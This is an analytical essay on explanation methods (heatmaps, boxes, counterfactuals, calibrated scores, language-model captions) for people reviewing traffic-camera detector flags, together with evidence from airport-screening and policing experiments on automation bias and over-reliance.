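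In the invented picture, covering the hand reduces the score from 0.94 to 0.30. Covering the face reduces it only to 0.90, and covering the steering wheel to 0.93. The heatmap is therefore red over the hand and pale everywhere else, and the reviewer learns that the score depends mainly on that area. But the patch removed the fingers, the raised position of the hand and any phone, so the fall of 0.64 could be due to any of them. If the detector has learned that a hand near an ear means a phone, as Tim Hansen suspected of the Dutch detector, the numbers could be the same for an empty hand.

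The patch can also distort the result. A grey square on a driver's cheek makes a picture unlike anything in the training set, and the score may fall partly for that reason. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixels, and other researchers fill it with a blurred copy of the original.

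Occlusion can also miss important clues when either of two clues is enough to keep the score high. Suppose a different detector responds to both the hand and the raised elbow. It gives 0.94 when both are visible, 0.90 with the hand covered, 0.92 with the elbow covered, and 0.10 with both covered. Covering one patch at a time lowers the score by only 0.04 or 0.02, so the heatmap is almost blank, although the two clues together account for nearly the whole score.

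A method called SHAP deals with this by averaging a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. The hand adds 0.82 when the elbow is covered and 0.04 when it is visible, an average of 0.43. The elbow's average is 0.41. The two add up to 0.84, the full difference between 0.94 and 0.10. With a hundred patches there are too many combinations to try, so software estimates the averages from a sample.

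A related method, LIME, runs the detector on many slightly altered copies of the picture and fits a simple formula to the results. *Explainable AI techniques [2/3]* (Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat, 2025), an overview from the innovation lab of the French data protection authority, warns that such estimates can be unstable for images because images contain so many pixels. Occlusion, SHAP and LIME need only the detector's inputs and outputs, so a police force could use them even if the supplier kept the network secret.

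### Grad-CAM and its smooth red patch

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a faster method that uses the network's internal calculations. An image network produces many feature maps, which are coarse grids recording how strongly a learned pattern, such as a curved edge or something like a finger, appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM starts from the gradient of the class score, meaning how much the "phone" score would change if one value in a feature map changed slightly. For each feature map *k*, it averages this gradient over the whole grid to get a weight. It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and keeps only the positive part:

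$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here *y* is the "phone" score before the network converts it to a probability, *A^k_ij* is the value of map *k* in cell (*i*, *j*), *Z* is the number of cells, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

The reviewer would see a smooth red patch over the hand, and probably over some of the ear and cheek. The heatmap starts as a coarse grid, which has only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe. If the picture shows 1.4 metres of the car's interior across its width, each cell is 10 centimetres wide, which is wider than most phones. Software stretches the grid to fit the photograph, so the heatmap looks more detailed than it is. The heatmap cannot show whether the score came from the edge of a phone or from the fingers around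 it.

The colours can mislead too. Software usually rescales each heatmap so that its highest value is 1, so a picture with a score of 0.55 can have a spot as red as one with a score of 0.99. In an extreme case, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and the network became more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. Its score for "cat" was practically zero, yet the Grad-CAM map for "cat" still marked the cat. They present this as a strength of the method, but for a reviewer it is more of a warning that a red patch over a phone doesn't mean the detector gave "phone" a high score.

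Grad-CAM can also mark places that the network did not use. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) trace this to Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients. Suppose one feature map has the value 2 at both the driver's hand and the headrest. The gradient is +3 at the hand and −1 at the headrest, so the feature at the headrest lowers the score for a phone. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature values by the average gradient, +1, and gives both places the value 2. HiResCAM multiplies each value by the gradient at the same place and gets 6 for the hand and −2 for the headrest, so only the hand is red.

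A proof shows that HiResCAM marks only the places that raised the score, but it covers only networks with a simple final stage. In some of these networks, the two methods give the same map. An operator who wants to use either method therefore has to know how the supplier built the detector.

Designers can learn more from heatmaps than reviewers can because designers look at many at once. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses and found from the heatmaps that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training set, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses to the set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A designer who found red patches on empty hands and raised elbows could likewise add pictures of drivers scratching their heads.

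### Heatmaps that barely depend on the detector

An edge detector is simple software that marks sharp changes in brightness. It would trace the driver's fingers neatly, and the result could pass for an explanation even though the software was never trained on phones. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some heatmap methods produce strikingly similar pictures, and they devised two tests to identify those methods.

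In the first test, researchers replaced a trained network's numbers with random ones, layer by layer, and remade the heatmap. The network could no longer recognize anything, so a heatmap that explained what it had learned should have changed a lot. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A heatmap that reflects the connection between pictures and their correct labels should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

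Grad-CAM passed both tests, and so did the plain gradient, which marks the pixels where a small change would alter the score most. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. It produces attractively sharp heatmaps, but they hardly changed when the network's numbers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those heatmaps by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

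Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one, gave mixed results. The positive and negative values were scrambled, as they should have been, but the object's outline was still visible. Someone looking at such a heatmap of a driver could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

Gornet and Maxwell write that heatmaps have been criticized for failing these tests, and that the explanations are therefore independent of the model and its training data. This is too broad, because Grad-CAM, one of the methods they mention, passed. They are more convincing when they say that a heatmap should not look the same whether or not the driver is wearing a seat belt. The same applies to a hand with a phone and a hand without one.

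Later work has also weakened the case against the methods that failed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test pictures contain a single central object. Even a network with random numbers may respond to that object, so its heatmap can look like the trained network's without the method being at fault. They built harder pictures by placing two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation passed this test, marking the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. A picture of a driver with one raised hand is rather like the easier pictures, because the hand stands out most.

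In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that random noise scores very well on the randomization test, because no two patterns of noise look alike. They also found that Guided Backpropagation was clearly better than the plain gradient at predicting which patches would lower the model's score if covered.

Researchers now use the tests more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test with random numbers as a complementary check and acknowledges its shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists Guided Backpropagation as failing, but reports mixed results for the Grad-CAM family and notes that results depend on the implementation, the network and the pictures.

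An operator who plans to show heatmaps to reviewers should still run these tests, because a method that draws the same picture for a random network is useless to them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests from the original study's simple classifiers to networks that locate objects. Following Yona and Greenfeld, the operator could use pictures of drivers with a phone in one hand and a cup in the other. A good "phone" heatmap should mark only the phone. But passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on what the detector has learned, and the detector may have learned the wrong thing.

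### Boxes around the supposed phone

A bounding box around the driver's hand can come from two different calculations. An object detector outputs the box's coordinates, a label such as "phone" and a score, and the flag depends on that output. The box then shows accurately which object the software labelled as a phone, but not why. A classifier gives only one score for the whole picture, so other software has to add the box afterwards.

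A box can be drawn from a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of a Grad-CAM map above 15% of its highest value and drew a rectangle around the largest connected piece. On a standard test, the label or the box was wrong for 56.5% of the pictures. The label was wrong for 30.4%, so the box was misplaced in more than a third of the pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Networks have improved a lot since 2016, but a box made this way still has all the heatmap's faults, including its coarse grid.

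Another way is to run a separate object detector on the flagged image. Gornet and Maxwell rightly object that its box would not represent the first model's decision, and add that getting a classifier to produce its own boxes would mean redesigning it. But a second detector might be more useful to the reviewer than a faithful box, because its result can contradict the first model's. If it detects no phone in the driver's hand, the reviewer has a reason to look again. If both models were trained on the same images, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the flag is correct.

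When a hand is in plain view, a box of either kind adds little and can do some harm. A box labelled "phone" suggests the answer before the reviewer has looked, and its lines may cover the thin edge of a device between the fingers. A button that hides the box would uncover that edge. A missing seat belt leaves no object to put a box around, so at best the software could mark the area where the strap should be.

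### What a score of 98% means

A detector's score often looks like a probability, but it is one only if somebody has checked it against correct answers. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right:

$$P(\text{phone} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

Of 1,000 pictures scored at 98%, about 980 should then show a phone. To check this, the operator has to collect pictures with similar scores, determine whether each one shows a phone, and count those that do. Like Queensland's weekly audits, this check would miss mistakes that reviewers share with the detector.

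A well-calibrated score of 98% means that about 98% of the images flagged with that score contain a phone. It doesn't measure how many phones the detector misses, and it may not hold for every kind of picture. Suppose the detector gives 1,000 pictures a score of 98% and is wrong about 20 of them, so the score is accurate overall. If 100 of those pictures show a hand at the ear and 15 of the hands are empty, the detector is right about only 85% of that group, but more than 99% of the other 900. A reviewer who relies on the 98% will trust the hand-at-ear pictures too much, even though they need the most careful review.

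Calibration can also go out of date, because a smaller share of flags is correct when phone use becomes rarer. A score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1 that a flag is correct. If phone use falls from 0.5% of drivers to 0.1%, those odds fall to roughly 10 to 1, or 91%.

A high score may also rest on the same clue as the reviewer's own judgement, such as the posture that the Dutch officer Jarno reasoned from. The score can help an operator decide which pictures to send for review and which need a second person, but it is a poor way to settle doubt when a reviewer can't find the phone.

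### Changing the picture until the flag disappears

A counterfactual explanation comes from a search for the smallest edit that would take the score below the threshold. If *d* measures how much an edited picture *x′* differs from the original *x*, and *t* is the threshold, the software looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x') < t$$

For the driver, the result would be an edited photograph of the same scene, which might show the hand without a dark edge between the fingers, or the arm lowered to the wheel. The two edits have very different meanings, as in this example of two hypothetical detectors with a threshold of 0.90.

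| Change to the picture | Score from a detector that responds to the phone | Score from a detector that responds to the raised hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Grey patch over the whole hand | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dark edge between the fingers removed | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Arm lowered to the wheel, no phone | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The two detectors' occlusion heatmaps would look the same over the hand, but their counterfactuals would differ. Removing the dark edge would cancel the flag from the detector that responds to the phone. The other detector would still flag the driver with an empty hand, so its flag is no reason to believe there is a phone. This difference is the most informative result any of these methods could give about the picture.

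Counterfactuals may help police officers understand a particular decision, as Gornet and Maxwell suggest, but the result in the table would be more useful to the people who train the officers. Once someone has found that the detector flags raised hands, a sentence in the manual can warn all reviewers, so they don't need a new edited photograph for each driver.

Counterfactuals can mislead as well. Several edits may cancel the same flag, and the software may show only one. The smallest edit may also be invisible, like the one that got the dog and cat classified as an airliner, so the software must be limited to changes that a person can see and that could occur in real life. A realistic photograph of the driver with an empty hand would also be a fabricated image of a person accused of an offence, so it should never go into the same file as the evidence.

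Concept-based explanations use ideas that a person can name, such as "raised arm" or "straight dark edge". An engineer collects pictures with and without a raised arm, finds the pattern inside the detector that separates them, and measures how strongly the "phone" score rises with that pattern. The reviewer might see a short list in which "raised arm" has a large effect and "dark edge" a small one. Somebody has to choose the concepts, so the list will omit any clue that nobody thought of. Berkouk and colleagues add that the parts of a network don't correspond neatly to human ideas, since one artificial neuron may respond to several of them. Concepts are therefore better suited to studying how a detector generally behaves than to deciding about one driver.

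### Showing similar pictures

Software can also show the reviewer earlier pictures that resemble the flagged one. Berkouk and colleagues describe a version that retrieves the training pictures that produced the most similar activity inside the network. In their example of handwritten digits, a badly written 8 and 9 are close to pictures of a 3 and a 4, which makes the network's mistakes easy to understand. For the driver with a hand at the ear, the screen might show three other drivers in the same position, each with a label saying whether there was a phone.

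Gornet and Maxwell find a similar technique, based on typical examples, unconvincing for individual decisions. Examples probably are unconvincing as explanations of the detector, but they can also show the reviewer how a phone at the ear differs from an empty hand at this camera angle. In one picture the fingers may be spread around something flat, and in another they may be curled into the hair. This could help with borderline images, because written criteria are hard to apply without seeing a few cases. Examples can also show what the operator counts as a violation, as with misplaced belts, which heatmaps and boxes cannot. Experiments have to show whether examples improve reviewers' decisions.

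The choice of examples affects what a reviewer expects to see. If 97% of the stored pictures are confirmed violations, three chosen at random would all be confirmed violations 91% of the time, and a reviewer who had seen three phones would expect a fourth. It would be better to show the closest confirmed pictures beside the closest rejected ones. But if similarity is measured by the detector's internal activity, a detector that responds to raised hands will retrieve pictures of raised hands, whatever the fingers are doing. The operator also has to be sure of the labels, because reviewers shown a driver who was wrongly fined and never objected would learn to repeat the mistake. A few dozen carefully checked and anonymized examples would probably be enough.

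### Reasons written by a language model

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, can now write a reason for a flag. For the hand at the ear, the screen might show "The driver is holding a dark phone to the right ear." The model generates this sentence from the picture and its instructions. If it is separate from the detector, it has no access to the calculations behind the score, so it can describe the picture, but any reason it gives for the flag is only a guess.

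In *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish explanations that people find plausible from faithful ones, which reflect the model's actual reasoning. They write that prompted explanations tend to favour plausibility over faithfulness. An explanation can also describe something that is not in the picture. Whether it is faithful and whether it matches the picture are independent questions, as these invented cases show.

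| | The score depends on what the sentence mentions | The score depends on something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The sentence is true of the picture** | "There is a dark edge below the fingers." It is a phone, and the score collapses when an editor removes it. | "There is a dark edge below the fingers." It is a phone, but the score depends on the raised hand. |
| **The sentence is false** | "There is a phone below the fingers." It is a shadow that the detector mistook for a phone. | "The driver is holding a black phone." The hand is empty, and the score depends on the raised hand. |

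A true description of the picture is more useful to a reviewer than a faithful explanation of why the detector flagged it. The reviewer can use the sentence about the dark edge to decide where to look, whatever the detector's reason was. A designer who wants to correct the detector needs the faithful explanation, even if it refers to a shadow. Nejadgholi and colleagues make a similar distinction using the example of a drone that searches for unusual events. The operator needs to know why the behaviour is abnormal, while the developer needs to know why the model classified it as abnormal.

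Their example also includes a bus travelling on a bike path, an event for which text could be more useful than it is for phones. A sentence can explain why the bus's location is a problem, while a box can only mark the bus. Gornet and Maxwell see little use for captions when the detector only has to give a yes or no answer, which is a fair point about phones.

An operator can test whether the model's written reasons are true by giving it pictures of people holding an empty hand to the ear and counting how often it mentions a phone. The operator should run the test twice, once with a prompt that says the detector flagged the picture and once without. If the model mentions a phone only when the prompt includes the flag, its written reason repeats the detector's answer in more convincing words, and the reviewer may mistake it for a second opinion.

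Testing faithfulness requires access to the detector. If the sentence cites a dark edge, an engineer can remove the edge from the picture and see whether the score falls. If it stays at 0.91, as in the table of edits above, the edge was not the reason for the flag. The engineer should repeat this on many pictures, because a reason can be faithful for one driver but not another.

The form of the text matters too. Nejadgholi and colleagues propose that the drone system state its decision, contrast the expected behaviour with what it observed, and give a level of confidence. They also consider it desirable for an explanation to acknowledge its own limits. For the driver, the text could read: "Right hand at the ear. Dark area between two fingers. No screen, camera or logo visible." This is less persuasive than a sentence about a man on the phone, but the reviewer can check every part of it against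 the picture. A confidence level written by a language model needs the same calibration test as a detector's score, and the operator should leave it out until someone has done that test.

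## Experiments on aids and explanations for image reviewers

Researchers have to watch people use boxes, heatmaps and written reasons to find out whether these aids improve decisions. The most useful experiments come from airport security, where screeners do a job much like reviewing traffic images. Software draws a red frame around anything in a bag's X-ray image that might be explosive, and the screener decides whether to have the bag searched, often within 15 seconds. In an experiment, the researchers know what is in every bag, so they can count the screener's mistakes. The auditors in Queensland and Victoria had no such count for their reviewers.

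Advice that suits an airport can be bad for a traffic office, though, because a wrong alarm delays an air passenger by a few minutes, while a wrongly confirmed traffic flag gets a driver fined.

### Three versions of an explosives detector

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners at a simulated checkpoint. The screeners looked for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A complete bomb has wires, a detonator and a power source, which screeners learn to recognize in training. A bare explosive has none of these and often looks like a harmless lump of organic material.

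The researchers compared three versions of the detector that draws the red frames. The figures come from *Science & Security* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss research centre for security screening. The last row of the table is a calculation for a real checkpoint where 1.5% of images contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated.

| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector | Sensitive detector, switched on for a quarter of bags |
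|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives flagged | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| Harmless bags flagged | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision in the experiment | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Alarms that screeners followed | 28% | 48% | 32% |
| Precision at a real checkpoint | 6% | 15% | 6% |

The sensitive and strict detectors are equally good at telling explosives from harmless bags and differ only in their threshold. Psychologists measure this ability with a number called d′:

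$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The result is about 1.9 for both detectors, and about 0.8 for the one that is usually off. Screeners found more bare explosives when they used a detector with a high d′. How often they followed an alarm depended on precision instead.

At a precision of 30%, the screeners followed 30% of the alarms, the same share as someone who never made a mistake, but they often followed the wrong ones. With the sensitive detector, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, and so found fewer of these explosives than the detector did alone. They still followed true alarms more often than false ones, so their choices weren't random. They also found 79% to 88% of the complete bombs with every version of the detector, including the one that flagged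 only 21% of them.

Dismissing true alarms after many false ones is known as the cry-wolf effect. It could be stronger at a real checkpoint, where precision is much lower than it was in the experiment. Queensland's contractor staff work under similar conditions, since they reject about nineteen flags in twenty. They may do better than the screeners, because a phone at a driver's ear is much easier to recognize than an explosive without wires, but they could well dismiss true flags when the phone is half hidden in a lap.

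If precision is below 50%, CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every bag that triggers an alarm for a second check, by hand or with a test for traces of explosive. That check supplies evidence that the X-ray image lacks. A guard can get such evidence about an abandoned bag by walking over to it. A traffic office can't search the car a week later, so an instruction to confirm every flag would only produce more wrongful fines.

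### Boxes on easy and difficult images

A frame shows a screener where to look, which should matter most when an image is cluttered. Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Merks and Schwaninger (2022) tested this in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* with 100 screeners, and analysed the results of 98. They hid bombs, guns and knives in laptops and other electrical goods such as kettles. Two groups saw the electronics in plastic trays, one with frames on the images and one without. A third group saw them inside packed bags, with frames.

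Each screener judged 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. In the groups with frames, the detector flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images, a precision of 26%.

| With frames | Electronics in a tray | Electronics in a packed bag |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Unflagged bombs missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs found (calculated) | 54% | 39% |

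The detector alone found 75% of the bombs, so the screeners missed many that it had already marked. With trays, frames helped screeners find more bombs than the group without frames, but they also raised nearly twice as many false alarms. No group saw packed bags without frames, so the experiment shows that difficult images led to worse decisions but not whether frames helped with them.

A frame helps the screener find an object faster, but the screener still has to decide what it is. If the image doesn't show whether the object is a battery or an explosive, the frame doesn't help the screener decide. Similarly, a box around a dark object on a driver's lap doesn't show whether it is a phone or a wallet.

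Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed bombs without frames to screeners relying too much on the detector to mark them. This is plausible, but each screener was shown only four such bombs, and those in packed bags were also harder to see. The problem matters more for a control-room operator, who watches live video whether or not an alert appears, than for a traffic reviewer, who never sees images the detector doesn't flag.

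All the screeners knew how often the detector caught bombs and how often it raised false alarms, and they had practised on 56 images with feedback. They still made these errors. This preparation may have reduced the errors, but the experiment had no uninformed group for comparison. The screeners' answers to a questionnaire about trust in the detector had no significant relationship with how often they followed it. An operator who wants to know how reviewers use a detector should therefore look at their decisions, because asking whether they trust it may reveal very little.

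### When the box is in the wrong place

A box can do harm when it marks one object and the real problem is elsewhere in the image. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested this with 112 screeners in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* and analysed the results of 99. The detector targeted only bombs, but the screeners also had to find guns and knives. It correctly flagged 48 of 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms.

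One group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, another saw them only on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, and a third saw half of each. The miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when some or all of the false alarms were on bags with weapons. The effect on guns, which are larger and easier to recognize, was weaker and less consistent. All the groups found at least 90% of the bombs, and the time they took did not differ significantly.

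The screeners recognized many of the wrong frames as wrong, but this didn't help, possibly because they stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. Reviewers of traffic images could make a similar mistake, because one photograph can show both a phone offence and a missing belt. A reviewer who establishes that the "phone" in a box is a wallet may move on without checking the driver's shoulder for a belt. If the belt is missing, the offender escapes, but nobody is wrongly fined.

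These experiments are closer to real review work than most research on explanations, because the participants were professionals judging realistic images under a time limit. Detectors have since improved. In 2021 CASRA already expected computed tomography machines, which produce a three-dimensional picture of a bag, to bring false alarms below 5%. That would weaken the cry-wolf effect, but a wrong box could still distract the screener.

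### Why people miss what they rarely see

Explosives were far more common in these experiments than in real luggage. This matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

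*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes it to a shift in how people respond. Someone who has answered "nothing there" ninety times in a row needs stronger evidence before saying anything else. Up to a point this is rational. If *p* is the share of pictures with a target, a person who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should report a target when

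$$\frac{P(\text{what I see} \mid \text{target})}{P(\text{what I see} \mid \text{no target})} > \frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evidence has to favour a target only slightly when *p* is 50%, but by 99 to 1 when *p* is 1%. At an airport, a missed bomb is far worse than a needless search, so screeners should require much less than 99 to 1. They apparently respond more to how often they see a target than to how bad a miss would be.

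The same shift can work in the opposite direction. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) raised the share of simulated bags with a target to 98%, and false alarms became more common. An officer in Rennes who received only glaring cases would likewise see mostly correct flags. If 97% of flags are correct and both kinds of error are weighted equally, the officer can confirm a picture under the formula even when what it shows is up to 32 times as likely for an innocent driver as for a guilty one. This may keep total errors down, but it is unfair to the driver, who is entitled to a decision about her own picture, whatever other drivers were doing.

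In Queensland, the effect would lead the contractor's staff to miss offences and the revenue office to wrongly confirm flags. Neither prediction has been tested on traffic images, and Wolfe's volunteers had much less practice than professional image reviewers.

### Test images with known answers

Airports counter the prevalence effect with threat image projection, in which software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Together with undercover tests, this raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2–4%. It also gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get and lets the airport measure each screener's performance.

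A traffic office could do the same, but it should insert whichever kind of image its reviewers rarely see. That means clear violations for contractors who reject nearly everything, and false alarms, such as a driver scratching her head, for officers who confirm nearly everything. In the invented strict-threshold example, a reviewer sees about 310 flags, of which about 10 are wrong. Adding 30 known false alarms would raise the share of wrong flags from 3% to 12% and add about a tenth to the reviewer's work.

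These images would also provide the missing error rate, though precise estimates need many of them. If a reviewer rejects all *n* test false alarms, the office can say with 95% confidence that the reviewer's true rate of wrongful confirmations is below roughly

$$q = \frac{3}{n}$$

Three hundred faultless answers would therefore show an error rate below 1%. French officers would need a rate of one in 10,000 to match speed cameras, and demonstrating that would take about 30,000 test images without a mistake. Nobody is likely to test one officer on that many images, but a national centre could reach the total by combining the results of all its staff over a few years.

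The practice has some drawbacks. The software has to remove every test image before it can lead to a fine. If the images look artificial or repeat, reviewers will learn to recognize them, and the results will overstate how well they perform. Reusing photographs of real drivers raises the privacy problems that led the Dutch police to delete rejected pictures. Staff could avoid those privacy problems by posing for the photographs themselves in front of the same cameras, with a phone, a wallet or an empty hand.

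### Police officers and advice they already agreed with

In *Just Like I Thought*, the best-known experiment on explanations with police officers, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen asked 124 Dutch officers where they would go to intercept offenders after a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers saw maps, not images of suspects. For each crime, the map showed two locations, and the researchers had worked out from interviews with police which one officers would normally favour. A mock AI system recommended either that location or the other one, with or without a short reason, such as that robbers often flee by motorway.

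Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Recommendations that matched the location officers usually favour averaged 5.3, both with and without a reason. Those that didn't match averaged 4.7 without a reason and 5.0 with one. Overall, agreement with professional judgement had a significant effect on trust, but giving a reason did not. The data are still consistent with reasons raising trust by up to 0.4 points. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 27% higher odds of following the recommendation.

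Selten and colleagues conclude that automation bias is less of a danger in such work than confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The published article omits a group of officers who received no recommendation, the best guide to whether the system changed anyone's choice. An earlier thesis on the same experiment, *Can explainable ai mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), includes this group. When the three crimes are combined, advice that matched the officers' judgement made them more likely to choose that location, and contrary advice had no significant effect. But in the stabbing case, where only 8% of unadvised officers chose the less obvious location, an unexplained recommendation to go there led a significant number to choose it. Selten calls the evidence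 on following advice "mixed".

The experiment also had no correct answer, so its results cannot distinguish good judgement from bias. An officer may be right to give more weight to advice that fits years of experience. Officers took part through an online survey, without the pressure of a real pursuit. Using real officers is an advantage, but the experiment is otherwise of very little use as a guide to image review.

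It does suggest one way false alarms could get through. An officer who already expects a phone because of the driver's posture, as Jarno did, may feel more certain after reading an explanation that points to the same raised hand.

*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) compared text, pictures and a combination of both as ways to explain predictive policing software, which forecasts crime, to retired police officers and members of the public. The combination increased the retired officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions, and none of the explanations helped people reach an appropriate level of trust in the system. Forecasts are harder to check than photographs because nobody can tell whether a forecast is true by looking at it.

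Bruijnes and colleagues, who draw on research with the Dutch police, see an explanation as one of several influences on whether officers rely on a system appropriately. Ideally, they write, it gives the officer grounds to follow, reject or cross-check a recommendation. The reasons in the map experiment gave officers nothing to cross-check, because a general statement such as "Robbers often flee by motorway" is true whether or not these particular robbers did.

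### Heatmaps and similar pictures tested on the public

Experiments with members of the public have tested more directly whether a visual explanation helps people notice a wrong answer. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) showed nearly 1,000 people explanations from four methods, including Grad-CAM heatmaps and methods that compare parts of a picture with typical examples. The explanations made people more likely to believe the network, even when it was wrong, and they still could not reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Many of the pictures were of birds whose species most participants could not have named themselves.

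Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 lay people and 11 experts to accept or reject a network's label for a picture, a task that resembles a reviewer's. Heatmaps were no more effective than similar pictures from the training set. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, people who used heatmaps did worse than the network alone.

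This gives some support to showing reviewers a few carefully chosen examples. Someone who doesn't know what a particular terrier looks like can compare the dog with three photographs of that breed, whereas a red patch on its ear helps only if they already know what the ear should look like. Misplaced belts may be a similar case, but phones are not, since everyone knows what they look like and the difficulty is usually that the picture doesn't show enough of the object.

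Both experiments used untrained participants with little at stake and networks that are now old. Today's detectors make fewer mistakes on such pictures, but reviewers won't necessarily be better at catching the mistakes that remain, because those are rarer and probably harder to spot.

The pattern extends beyond images. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse than the system alone when the system was better. The airport screeners fit this pattern for explosives in electronics, since they found fewer bombs with the detector's help than the detector found alone.

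A lower average score is not enough reason for an office to remove a partner, because one kind of error in this task is much worse than the other. A reviewer who dismisses many correct flags but catches nearly every false alarm may reduce overall accuracy and still give innocent drivers the protection they need.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations may help in some experiments and not in others because people check a machine's output only when checking is worth the trouble. On this view, an explanation helps when it makes checking less work than doing the task again. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation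 was to use, and how much money they could earn by being right.

The idea can be put as a simple inequality. Let *ε* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a flag is wrong, *L* the cost to the reviewer of confirming a wrong flag, *c* the effort of checking without an explanation, and *c*ₑ the effort of checking with one. A reviewer who weighs effort against the expected cost of a mistake will check unaided if *c* is less than *εL*. An explanation persuades someone to check who otherwise would not have bothered only if

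$$c_e < \varepsilon L \le c$$

For a long video, the gap between *c* and *c*ₑ can be very large. If software flags a bag on a station platform as abandoned, an operator might have to watch forty minutes of recording to find out who left it. A marker at the moment the owner walks away reduces this to ten seconds. Similarly, the kerb map in a bus-lane case saves the reviewer from having to look up where the lane ends.

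When a phone is clearly visible in an image, an aid can save the reviewer almost no time. Checking the hand takes two or three seconds, and looking at a heatmap first would probably take longer. Reviewers who don't bother to look probably skip the check because *εL* is too small: the flags are nearly always right, and nothing happens to the reviewer when one is wrong. Test images raise both *ε* and *L*, because they make wrong flags more common and ensure that somebody notices careless answers. If this explanation is right, test images should improve the review of phone images more than any explanation of the detector would. The likely exception is a box around a small object in a dark footwell, because finding the object takes time.

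The account also fits the map experiment, where the reasons contained nothing officers could check, but it has at least two gaps. One is that it assumes checking will reveal the answer. The screeners could see exactly where the red frame was, but for some of the framed lumps, no amount of checking could have shown whether they were explosive. The screeners needed more evidence, as reviewers do when a belt is hidden under a coat.

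It also doesn't account for misleading explanations. In *HIVE*, people became more confident in wrong predictions after seeing explanations for them, which suggests that an explanation can lower *ε* as well as the effort of checking. The written explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* may have had a similar effect, since they made people follow correct advice more often but didn't make them better at overriding wrong advice. Most of the direct evidence comes from mazes, where anyone can verify the answer by tracing the path with a finger, but few flagged images can be checked with that certainty.

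### Judging before the detector's answer appears

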